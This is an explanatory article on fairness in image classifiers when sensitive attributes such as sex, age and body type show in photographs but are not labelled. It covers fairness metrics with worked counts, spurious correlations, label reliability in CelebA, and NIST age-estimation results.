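# Fairness in image classifiers when sensitive attributes are visible in the pixels but not labelled

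## What changes when the sensitive attribute is in the picture and not in a column?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". Fairness researchers study whether these programs work worse, or answer differently, for some kinds of people than for others. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age, skin tone or body type, that should not lead a classifier to treat people worse. People who share one value of the attribute, such as all the men in a dataset, form a group. The target is what the classifier has to predict.

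Many fairness methods come from work on tables, where each person is a row and sex or age is a column. A viewer can usually guess a person's sex and rough age from a photograph, but the training data may contain only the pixels and the target. A classifier trained on this data can still treat men and women differently, and its developers may have no way of noticing because nobody recorded each person's sex.

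### How developers train a classifier

To build a smile detector, developers start with photographs in which people have marked who is smiling, and split them into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and use the validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, to estimate how the finished model will do on new pictures. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 162,770 training, 19,867 validation and 19,962 test pictures for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs that many fairness studies use.

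Fitting means choosing the model's internal numbers so that its average error on the training set is as small as possible. For n photographs x₁ to xₙ with targets y₁ to yₙ, a model f, and a loss ℓ that grows as a prediction gets worse, training looks for the f that minimises

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the photographs. The formula does not include sex, and every photograph counts equally, so a group with few photographs has little effect on the result. Developers now often start with a large network that already works on images in general. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) freezes such a network and trains only a small add-on for the task, but without a fairness measure, training the add-on also only minimises average error.

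A classifier can be accurate on average and still do badly on one subgroup, meaning the set of people who share a sensitive attribute and a target value, or two sensitive attributes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network on CelebA to tell blond hair from dark and measured its accuracy for each combination of hair colour and sex. Test accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst of the four subgroups. Training accuracy did not reveal this failure, because it was 99.9% even in the worst subgroup. The smallest subgroup, blond men, had 1,387 training pictures. The researchers could measure accuracy by subgroup only because CelebA records the sex of the person in each picture.

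### A loan table and a photograph

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) is a table of 30,000 borrowers in Taiwan with 23 features each. Hugging Face's *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* lists the columns, which include credit limit, age, repayment status and SEX (1 for male, 2 for female). An analyst can use the SEX column to compare default rates, and can draw equal numbers of men and women or delete the column with one line of code each. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) notes that many algorithms that repair data before training work only on structured data like this.

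Deleting the sensitive column does not reliably remove the information it held. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this "fairness through unawareness" because other features often allow a good guess at the missing one, a problem they call redundant encodings. Still, the Taiwanese table has only 22 other named features, and an analyst can check how well each one predicts sex.

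Real tables are messier than this. In German Credit, another loan table, marital status and sex share a column. A documentation mistake led users to believe they could recover sex from it, but according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) they cannot. Some lenders have no such column at all. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a US rule under which creditors must be fair without collecting an applicant's race or sex.

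A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. No single number records the person's sex. A viewer infers it from thousands of numbers together, and these may come from pixels outside the person. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to train classifiers to tell pictures of people labelled female from pictures of people labelled male, hiding different parts of the image each time. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, so guessing scores 50%.

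| What remained of the picture | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The average red, green and blue of the whole picture | 58.0% |

Where people take photographs may explain the surprising result in the last row. Meister and colleagues suggest that many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. They also ran an existing method that learns to mask whatever reveals sex, and 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background, where a classifier may need them for its actual task. A developer therefore can't remove sex from such pictures and keep everything else. A tightly cropped face has less background to reveal sex,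 but it consists mostly of the features people use to judge it. None of this proves that a smile detector will use these cues, and Meister and colleagues say that a cue can be present without harming anyone.

Balancing a dataset by drawing as many men as women requires knowing which pictures show men and which show women. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) points out that several sensitive attributes in one picture make it hard both to detect bias and to collect balanced data. Tables tend to come with group labels, which state the group each person belongs to. For images, Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) observe in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* that people usually have to add these labels by hand, which is expensive and can conflict with privacy law. Such labels mostly record how an annotator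 perceived the person, who may disagree.

### Measuring the gap

The fairness measures themselves carry over from tables to pictures unchanged. Hardt and colleagues define theirs on the prediction, the target and the group alone, and whether the input was a loan file or a photograph makes no difference. Write Ŷ = 1 when the detector answers "smiling", Y = 1 when the person really is smiling, and A for the person's group. With two groups, everything the measures need fits into eight counts. Here they are for an invented test on 500 women, of whom 300 smile, and 500 men, of whom 200 smile:

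| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, and the detector finds it | 285 | 150 |
| Smiling, and the detector misses it | 15 | 50 |
| Not smiling, but the detector flags a smile | 20 | 15 |
| Not smiling, and the detector agrees | 180 | 285 |

Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives the positive answer equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

The detector flags 305 of the 500 women (61%) and 165 of the 500 men (33%), so the demographic parity gap is 28 points. A detector that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 20 points, because 60% of these women and 40% of these men are smiling. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the target is more common in one group. They add that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from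 the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

Equal opportunity compares only the people for whom the positive answer is correct:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

The detector finds 285 of 300 smiling women (95%) and 150 of 200 smiling men (75%). These true positive rates differ by 20 points, which is the equal opportunity gap. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

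Equalized odds adds the false positive rates, so the equation has to hold for people who are not smiling as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The detector wrongly flags 20 of 200 unsmiling women (10%) and 15 of 300 unsmiling men (5%). It is more likely to call a woman smiling, whether or not she is. The gap between women and men is 20 percentage points for smiling people and 5 for unsmiling people, and papers combine the two gaps into one number in different ways. Tang and colleagues take the average, which here is 12.5. Jung and colleagues, who call their measure one of equal opportunity, compute both the average and the maximum, which is 20.

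Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the groups G that a study defines:

the minimum over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

Worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which groups were compared. The detector is right about 465 of 500 women (93%) and 435 of 500 men (87%). *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares groups, which gives a worst-group accuracy of 87%. Sagawa and colleagues compare subgroups, which gives 75%, the detector's accuracy on smiling men.

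Real smile detectors can have smaller gaps between groups than the invented one. Tang and colleagues trained one on CelebA with no fairness measure. It was 89.6% accurate, with gaps of 16.4 points in demographic parity, 6.9 in equal opportunity and 5.2 in equalized odds. Their results also support the objection to demographic parity. They trained a classifier to predict sex on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, and it was 97.3% accurate. Between younger and older people, its equal opportunity gap was only 1.3 points, but its demographic parity gap was 19.5.

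### The same detector without the sex labels

Now suppose that nobody recorded the sex of the 1,000 people. The eight counts reduce to four: the detector finds 435 smiles, misses 65, wrongly flags 35 people and correctly leaves 465 unflagged. Its overall accuracy is still (435 + 465) / 1,000, or 90%, and its pooled true and false positive rates are 87% and 7%. But these counts cannot be used to compare women with men or to calculate any of the other accuracies above.

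Suppose a second detector finds 261 of the 300 smiling women and 174 of the 200 smiling men, and wrongly flags 14 unsmiling women and 21 unsmiling men. Its true positive rate is 87% for both sexes and its false positive rate is 7% for both, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its pooled counts are the same as the first detector's: 435 true positives, 65 false negatives, 35 false positives and 465 true negatives. Without sex labels, no calculation on the test set can distinguish this detector from the first, which misses a quarter of the men's smiles.

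Even the direction of the gap is unknown. If all 65 missed smiles belonged to men, the true positive rates would be 100% for women and 67.5% for men. If they all belonged to women, the rates would be about 78% for women and 100% for men. Calculating these bounds also requires knowing how many of the smiling people are women, and an unlabelled test set does not include that count.

### Who has the labels, and where

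Methods for fair image classification make different assumptions about group labels, and four situations cover most of them.

The easiest case is having group labels on all the data. The methods of Sagawa and colleagues and Tang and colleagues need a group label for every training image, but not once the classifier is in use. *FairReL* (2026) takes the same approach to detecting faked images of people, and the finished detector receives only the image. *FairReL* argues that group labels are needed in training because, without them, one cannot know which groups a detector performs poorly for.

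Other methods train without group labels but assume they are available for a validation set. In CelebA, that would mean labelling the 19,867 validation pictures but not the 162,770 training pictures. Yang and colleagues found that successful algorithms of this kind still rely on the validation labels to choose between versions of a model. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still need thousands of them.

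Sometimes group labels exist for some of the images, or for a different dataset. Jung and colleagues study a training set in which every image has a target label but only a fraction, say 10%, have a group label. They also add outside images that have target labels but no group labels. Wang and colleagues survey methods that learn about the groups from another dataset, or from a third party that holds the sensitive records, and apply that knowledge to the unlabelled images.

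Finally, there may be no group labels anywhere. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) describes a method that sorts medical images into clusters by appearance, seven in the preferred version, and evens out performance across them. The clusters matched demographic groups only weakly, though they did track how often a lesion was malignant. The method still improved fairness between demographic groups on three datasets, which could be measured because those datasets had demographic labels for testing. A hospital with no demographic labels could train the same model, but it could not check whether the model was fair between demographic groups among its own patients.

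## How does a classifier become biased by an attribute it was never given?

Ordinary training keeps any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average error on the training set. If the women in the photographs smile more often than the men, features that distinguish women from men help predict smiles, and a network can learn to rely on them even without sex labels. This can happen only if the pictures reveal the attribute and the attribute helps predict the label in the training data. A group can also fare worse because the data contains few pictures of it, because annotators labelled it by a different standard, or because its pictures come from worse cameras.

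### What a picture reveals

Sex, as annotators perceive it, is easy to predict from a face. In *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Zhang, He and colleagues used a classifier with ordinary training to predict it correctly for 97.2% of CelebA's test pictures, about as often as Tang and colleagues did on UTKFace. Age is harder to predict, but programs can estimate it closely. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age estimators for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best one was off by 3.1 years on average on visa photographs.

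The evidence for body weight is weaker. CelebA has a label called "Chubby", which Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, count among 14 attributes that annotators applied fairly consistently. Their classifiers for these attributes reached an average precision of 83.9%, a score for how well a classifier ranks pictures that have the attribute above pictures that don't. But the label records annotators' impressions of faces, not measured body weight.

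Medical images can reveal things about a patient that a viewer would not expect. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) cite work in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with high accuracy, even after the researchers had degraded the images. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues also found that the internal activations of LLaVA, a model trained on images with text, carried information about demographic attributes such as sex.

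A network can encode a sensitive attribute without having seen labels for it. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, took three networks trained to recognise everyday objects and showed them faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled for race, age and sex. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these labels from the networks' activations. The probes separated the groups well on the pictures they were trained on but poorly on new ones. Krug and Stober also compared the groups' average activations, which differed most by age. Differences by sex appeared mainly between the ages of 10 and 59, when hairstyles, make-up and facial hair differ most. A smile detector built on such a network therefore starts with some of this information.

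A probe is a second classifier and may find information that the smile detector ignores, so its success doesn't prove that the detector uses sex. A gap in error rates doesn't prove it either. Beards hide mouths, so a detector might miss more men's smiles without using sex.

A more direct test is to change one feature of a face and check whether the classifier's output changes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a smile detector on CelebA, then edited artificial faces to look older or younger, or to have more make-up or a beard. Some of the detector's predictions flipped even though the expression looked unchanged to them. The edits did not always isolate one feature, since adding make-up often changed the hair too. They chose not to edit sex itself because they thought the resulting images would reinforce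 stereotypes.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues made that edit, their classifiers' scores moved by an average of 0.09 for the 14 consistently labelled attributes. For arched eyebrows, the change was larger when the resulting combination was rare. The score moved by 0.41 when the edit produced a masculine face with arched eyebrows, which 2.3% of training pictures show, and by 0.094 when it produced a feminine face without them, which 33.7% show. This evidence is only suggestive, because the generator may be worse at drawing rare combinations.

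### How a correlation turns into errors

A spurious correlation is a link between the target and another feature that holds in the training data but is not a sound basis for prediction. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) report in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* that about 94% of the CelebA faces labelled blond are also labelled female. Being male is strong evidence against blond hair in this dataset, but being female does not settle hair colour, since CelebA also has plenty of dark-haired women. A hair-colour model that uses sex therefore tends to misclassify blond men, and Qiu and colleagues report that models do worse on this subgroup.

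Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of the correlation's strength. They drew training sets from CelebA in which 60% to 90% of the pictures showed either a smiling woman or an unsmiling man. Their main experiment used 20,000 pictures and a share of 90%. They tested the detector on CelebA's ordinary test set. The table compares their results with those of Denton and colleagues, who did not build an artificial correlation into their training data.

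| Subgroup | Accuracy, CelebA without added correlation (Denton and colleagues) | Training pictures in the 90% set | Accuracy, 90% set (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 95.0% | 9,000 | 95.4% |
| Smiling men | 88.8% | 1,000 | 70.1% |
| Unsmiling women | 83.5% | 1,000 | 81.7% |
| Unsmiling men | 88.1% | 9,000 | 98.6% |
| Everyone | 89.3% | 20,000 | 88.2% |

Both detectors miss more men's smiles than women's and wrongly detect more smiles on women. In the 90% set, the difference in missed smiles is 25.3 points, against 6.2 for Denton and colleagues, while overall accuracy is only about a point lower. The two teams used different networks and different amounts of data, so the correlation may not explain the whole difference. But within Zhang and colleagues' own series, the gap between the sexes also generally widened as the share rose from 60% to 90%, while overall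 accuracy stayed within a few points.

A little arithmetic shows why even a very good classifier would behave this way. Suppose the mouth alone suggests a probability m that a person is smiling, judged as if smiles and straight faces were equally common. Let β be the share of pictures that fit the pattern, so that a fraction 1 − β of the men in the training set smile. If mouths look the same on both sexes, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a man with this mouth is smiling:

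m / (1 − m) × (1 − β) / β

These odds favour a smile only when m is greater than β. For women, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 − β. At β = 60%, a man's mouth has to look more than 60% likely to be smiling, and a woman's more than 40%. At β = 90%, the thresholds are 90% and 10%, so the detector labels a broad grin as a smile on anyone but a faint smile only on a woman. This is the most accurate policy on the training set, but it may not be when the detector is used on people among whom the correlation is weaker.

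### Why the network learns the easy cue first

The calculation above assumes that the network already reads mouths well. Early in training it doesn't, and this gives sex a head start.

Suppose a very simple network with only two cues is trained on the 90% set. One cue is sex, which points to the right answer in 90% of the pictures, and the other is a crude mouth detector, which is right in 70%. The network multiplies each cue by a weight, which starts at zero, and adds the results. The loss is −log p, a common choice for classifiers, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Each picture then pushes a cue's weight up if the cue points to the right answer and down if it points to the wrong one, with a force of 1 − p.

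1. At the start, p is 0.5 for every picture. Sex is right for 18,000 pictures and wrong for 2,000, so the net push on its weight is 0.5 × 16,000 = 8,000. The mouth cue is right for 14,000 and wrong for 6,000, which gives 0.5 × 8,000 = 4,000. The weight on sex grows twice as fast.
2. Suppose the network gets as far as giving 90% probability to whatever answer sex suggests. The 18,000 pictures that fit the pattern now push with a force of only 0.1 each, or 1,800 in total. The 2,000 exceptions push the other way with 0.9 each, which is also 1,800. The weight on sex stops growing.
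3. The mouth cue still improves the predictions, but the total push on it has fallen from 4,000 to 1,440, because most pictures already have a small loss. The network goes on learning about mouths more slowly than it would have without the correlation.
4. A large network can eventually fit the remaining exceptions by memorising individual pictures. Every p then approaches 1, every push approaches zero, and little is left to reduce the weight on sex.

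Real networks learn both cues at once and have to build the mouth detector from pixels, so the numbers are only an illustration. But the final result matches Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour model, which was almost perfect on its training pictures and still failed on a subgroup in new ones. Qiu and colleagues cite work showing that retraining only the last layer can correct much of this failure. This suggests that the network usually learns the proper feature, but its last layer gives too much weight to the easy one.

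The harm a correlation does should then depend on which attribute is easier to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite Nam and colleagues' finding that a correlation affects a classifier only if the sensitive attribute is easier to learn than the target. They ranked CelebA's attributes by testing pairs against each other. Sex was easier to learn than every other attribute except glasses and hats, while being young was harder than all but four.

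Zhang and colleagues' results are a good test of this idea because they used sex and age each as both the target and the correlated attribute. When the target was sex and 90% of the training pictures followed a pattern linking sex to age, accuracy in the worst subgroup was 92.8% and the equalized odds gap was 5.4 points. When the target was age and the correlation with sex was equally strong, worst-subgroup accuracy fell to 42.0% and the gap rose to 52.0 points. Problems with the age labels may explain some of the difference, but a gap almost ten times as large fits the idea well.

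### How average error hides the problem

Developers often take their validation pictures from the same source as their training pictures. A validation set with the same make-up as the 90% set would be 45% smiling women, 45% unsmiling men and 5% each of the other two subgroups. With the accuracies in the table above, the smile detector would score 94.9% on it, compared with 88.2% on the ordinary test set, because the validation set would contain so few of the people the detector fails on.

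Blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA's training pictures, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be more than 99% accurate.

### Too few pictures, and why equal numbers are not enough

In the 90% set, smiling men are both rare and exceptions to the pattern, so it is hard to tell how much their rarity matters by itself. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They kept the correlation at 90% but supplied the smile label for only a tenth of the pictures, which left ordinary training with about 2,000 labelled examples, roughly 100 of them smiling men. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points, from 88.2% to 86.9%, while accuracy in the worst subgroup fell by 7.3 points, from 70.1% to 62.8%. A subgroup with few examples can lose only a few more before the network has too little variety to learn from.

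Datasets designed to be balanced can still have such shortages. Krug and Stober counted 2,972 training pictures of white women in their twenties in FairFace, but only 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. With 22 pictures, even measuring the problem is difficult, because one mistake changes the accuracy by 4.5 points.

Collecting as many men as women would not fix this. The 90% set already has 10,000 women and 10,000 men, as well as 10,000 smiling and 10,000 unsmiling people. The detector trained on it still missed 30% of men's smiles because sex and smiling were correlated. Removing the correlation would take 5,000 pictures of each combination of sex and smiling, which again requires sex labels.

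A model can even do worst on the largest group, and the group's size cannot explain that. Bhosale and colleagues tested several models that write reports on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection. Some did worse for patients recorded as white, who were the largest group.

### Labels that follow a different standard for men and women

Balancing the data also doesn't correct biased labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined CelebA's images and found that many of the men labelled "Young" looked much older than the women with the same label. They found similar problems with "Attractive", "Pointy Nose", "Receding Hair" and two labels for eyebrows.

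If annotators label a man who looks 45 as young and a woman who looks 45 as not young, a network can reproduce both labels only by taking sex into account. Sex then helps predict the label even if young and old people are equally common among men and women. The test labels have the same bias, so a network that reproduces them exactly will have a perfect score and no equalized odds gap, even though it treats a man and a woman who look the same age differently.

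In practice, networks don't copy the labels perfectly, and the gaps are larger for attributes labelled with a double standard. Ramaswamy and colleagues' ordinary classifiers had an average equal opportunity gap of 25.7 points on the six attributes with a double standard and 16.7 on the 14 without one. However, the attributes also differ in how common they are among men and women, which confounds the comparison. Smiling and blond hair are in the group of 14, so uneven labelling probably doesn't explain the gaps in smile and hair-colour detectors.

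### Differences in cameras and settings

Images of different groups may come from different places, with different light, poses and equipment. If one group's images are blurrier, a classifier will tend to make more mistakes on that group even if it uses only the relevant feature. A classifier can also use the setting as a shortcut. If a hospital treats sicker patients than its neighbours, the look of its X-ray images helps to predict disease, and its patients may also differ in age or race. Bhosale and colleagues cite evidence that device, site and viewing angle vary with patients' demographics, and that this affects model performance.

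Results from Hanaoka and colleagues show that a change of setting can make one age estimator less accurate but not another. For people aged 18 to 24, an estimator from the company Cognitec was off by an average of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 3.1 years on pictures taken at US border crossings. An estimator from the Czech Technical University was off by 3.5 years on the mugshots and 3.3 years on the border pictures. The people in the two collections differ as well as the cameras, so these figures do not isolate the effect of image quality.

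### Gaps in commercial systems

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought these problems to wide attention. It tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using a set of faces balanced by sex and skin type. According to Denton and colleagues, error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. Reporting the results only by sex or only by skin type would have understated the problem.

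Age estimation is a more current example. New laws require shops and websites to check customers' ages, and a camera is a cheap way to do it. An error can let a child through or turn an adult away. NIST has been testing age-estimation programs since 2024, and Hanaoka and colleagues report that accuracy depends strongly on sex, region of birth, age and image quality. NIST uses region of birth because it lacks records of ethnicity, and its *cvut 002*, a page of results for one program, calls birthplace "often a strong indicator" of ethnicity. ID Tech Wire's *No clear winner in NIST age estimation assessment* reports that errors in the first round were higher for women than for men, as they had been ten years earlier.

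The programs have improved since. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* gives figures from February 2026 for a program by the company ROC. Its average error was 2.5 years for South Asian women, 2.5 for West African men and 2.9 for West African women, the lowest any program had achieved for these groups. Three months later, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the error of a program by Innovatrics had fallen below 3.5 years for East African men and women.

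The same May 2026 update shows that the gap can also run against men. A program by Entrust failed to recognise 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as old enough, so men faced about twice the risk of a wrongful refusal. These were still the lowest and second-lowest such rates in the test so far.

NIST measures these gaps without access to the companies' training data, so it cannot determine which cause is responsible. For the related task of face recognition, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names a shortage of training pictures from a group as one possible cause. The most recent analysis, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026), notes that programs rank differently depending on the demographics of the people tested and the resolution of the images. A website that buys the program with the best overall score may therefore get one that works less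 well for its own users than a competing program would.

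## What do the face-attribute datasets measure?

Many of the results so far come from CelebA, which Liu and colleagues released in 2015 to train programs that recognise facial attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Sixteen of them used CelebA, the only image dataset among the nine most popular.

CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, about 20 of each. Every picture has 40 yes-or-no labels, from "Eyeglasses" and "Blond Hair" to "Oval Face" and "Attractive". In the recommended split, no celebrity appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier can't do well on the test set by memorizing faces.

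### Who chose the labels

Liu and colleagues say only that a professional labelling company supplied CelebA's labels. They neither describe the procedure nor estimate its accuracy, as Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, quote a slightly fuller account, in which the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the label "Male" could mean sex at birth, gender identity or outward appearance. They assume it means appearance, because strangers assigned it.

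Liu and colleagues did not design CelebA for fairness research, so later researchers had to choose sensitive attributes and targets from its 40 labels. Sattigeri and colleagues wanted a target that resembled a hiring decision. They chose "Attractive", despite its shortcomings, because it was the only label in the commonly used image datasets that recorded a judgement of quality. They used "Male" as the sensitive attribute. To study skin tone as well, they rated one picture of each celebrity on the Fitzpatrick scale of six skin types and copied the rating to that person's other pictures.

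In *Learning to Ignore*, Boedi and Grabner (2021) also paired "Male" with "Attractive". They write that about 77% of the pictures of women and 23% of the pictures of men are labelled "Attractive". They may have confused this with the share of faces labelled attractive that are women's, which Ramaswamy and colleagues found to be 77%. According to *SwordBench* (2026), women appear in 58.1% of the training pictures. Together these figures imply that about 68% of women's pictures and 28% of men's have the label.

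Ramaswamy and colleagues also used "Young" as a sensitive attribute. They used "Chubby" as a target, but it is one of the few CelebA labels that a study of body type could use as a sensitive attribute.

### How reliable the labels are

Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA pictures. The two agreed on at least 95% of the pictures for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, they disagreed on 512 pictures, about as many as if both had guessed at random.

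The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, often the same photograph with different brightness, and counted how often the two copies had contradictory labels. A rare label produces few contradictions even if people assign it at random, so the researchers divided each count by the number expected from random labelling. A score of 0% means the copies always match, and 100% means they contradict each other as often as random labels would. The table shows their results beside the counts from Ramaswamy and colleagues and *SwordBench*.

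| Label | Share of training pictures | Sex of most people with the label | Disagreements in 1,000 pictures | Contradictions in 5,068 pairs | Contradictions relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 41.9% | – | 23 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Smiling | 48.0% | 65% women | 141 | 196 | 7.7% |
| Blond Hair | 14.9% | 94% women | 101 | 112 | 8.3% |
| Young | 77.9% | 66% women | 169 | 190 | 9.7% |
| Attractive | 51.4% | 77% women | 377 | 482 | 19.3% |
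| Wavy Hair | 31.9% | 81% women | 299 | 441 | 19.4% |
| Chubby | 5.8% | 88% men | 110 | 159 | 24.0% |

Two copies of a picture can have the same label and both be wrong, so Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 pictures with each label value for the 12 most consistent attributes. They found errors in 4.2% of the pictures labelled male and 0.2% of those labelled female. But about 43% of the people labelled bald were not bald, 39% of those labelled as having a beard had none, and 21% of the mouths labelled closed were slightly open. The researchers suspect vague definitions, but they can't be sure without knowing how the company worked. They corrected the mouth labels, checking 60,858 pictures by hand, and a model trained on the new labels was more accurate than any previously reported for that attribute.

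Wu's two annotators agreed no better than chance on high cheekbones, yet the labels on duplicate faces contradicted each other only 13.6% as often as random labels would. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained classifiers that predicted the label very well. The company's labellers probably shared some standard that the two annotators did not know. A classifier can learn such a standard from the pictures. A high test score then means that it imitates the labellers well, whether or not other people would agree with them.

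### Body type

*SwordBench* reports that CelebA's "Chubby" label appears on 9,389 training, 1,216 validation and 1,058 test pictures. Men account for 87.65% of the faces with this label, so it applies to about 12% of men's training pictures and 1.2% of women's. The male celebrities may be heavier, or the labellers may have applied a different standard to women. CelebA has no measurements that could show which explanation is right.

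This overlap makes it hard to separate body type from sex. The invented smile detector from the first section found 75% of men's smiles and 95% of women's. Suppose it ignores weight and that smiling people have the same mix of sexes as everyone else. It would still find 77% of smiles on faces labelled chubby and 87% on the others, because most of the faces labelled chubby are men's. A study that compared only these two numbers would report a 10-point body-type gap that came entirely from sex. Comparing men labelled chubby with other men avoids this, but for women there are only about 1,160 training pictures and 130 test pictures labelled chubby. "Double Chin", the nearest alternative, has the same problem, since 88% of the faces with that label are men's.

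The label is also subjective. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples and judged it reasonably consistent, but Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 89% of the pictures, which is roughly what chance would produce for such a rare label. If each had marked 5.8% of the faces at random, they would have disagreed on about 109 in 1,000, and they actually disagreed on 110. This comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues don't report how many faces each person marked. The duplicate faces show that the original labels are better than random, but when at least one copy of a face had the label "Chubby", the other copy lacked it in more than a third of cases.

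People may agree on the clear cases and disagree on the rest. *MAAD-Face* (2020) trained a classifier on CelebA's labels, used it to label 3.3 million other pictures, and kept only its confident answers. Three people checked 50 faces that it had labelled chubby and 50 that it had not, and the labels matched their judgement 94% of the time. Leaving out uncertain cases makes a label more reliable, but it also removes the faces a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

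### Do other datasets solve these problems?

Several newer collections offer a better balance or different labels. The figures for the first three in this table come from Tan and colleagues.

| Dataset | Pictures | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | about 23,000 | 52% men |
| FairFace | about 100,000 | 53% men; seven ethnic groups, each 11% to 19% |
| FACET | about 30,000 | 76% men |
| FHIBE | 10,318 | almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions |

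A fifth dataset, LFWA+, has the same 40 attributes as CelebA, and its labels also came from a professional company. It is much smaller and reuses photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has an older set of labels produced by a program. The evaluators in *MAAD-Face* agreed with only 72% of those older labels, and for "chubby" the agreement was close to chance. Researchers who use these photographs therefore need to state which labels they used.

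FairFace is the best balanced of these datasets by sex and ethnicity, but not by age. Krug and Stober counted 25,598 training pictures of people in their twenties and 842 of people over 70. Combining race, age and sex gives 126 subgroups with an average of 688 pictures each, but the largest is 135 times the size of the smallest. Krug and Stober used at most 640 pictures from each subgroup in their experiments, which shrank the large subgroups but left the small ones unchanged.

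The labels in most of these datasets record how another person, or a program, judged the person pictured. For FHIBE, released in November 2025, Sony AI asked the people themselves. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that participants received details of the project and its risks before they consented. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025) lists labels for age, pronouns, ancestry, and hair and skin colour. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), participants could choose several regions of the world for their ancestry, so people of mixed ancestry were not forced into one group.

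The developers compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets and found that it had more self-reported labels than the others, though it was difficult and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) says the dataset is meant for evaluating programs, including how they perform with different cameras and lighting. FHIBE is about a twentieth of the size of CelebA and has an average of only 25 people per country or region. It can help to check a finished classifier, but narrow subgroups will be small.

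### Combinations that hardly occur

Some combinations of CelebA's labels are almost empty. Of the 6,642 training pictures labelled "Mustache", 99.96% are also labelled "Male". That leaves about three pictures labelled as women, and even those may be men with the wrong sex label. For this reason, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept only attributes found in between 1% and 99% of each sex, which left 26 of the 39 labels other than "Male". "Chubby" narrowly met the threshold, at 1.2% of women.

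They also tested how such an imbalance affects a classifier, using three training sets of equal size in which one sex made up 50%, 70% or 90% of the faces labelled as having high cheekbones. With ordinary training, the equal opportunity gap was 7.0 points at 50%, 19.6 at 70% and 31.3 at 90%.

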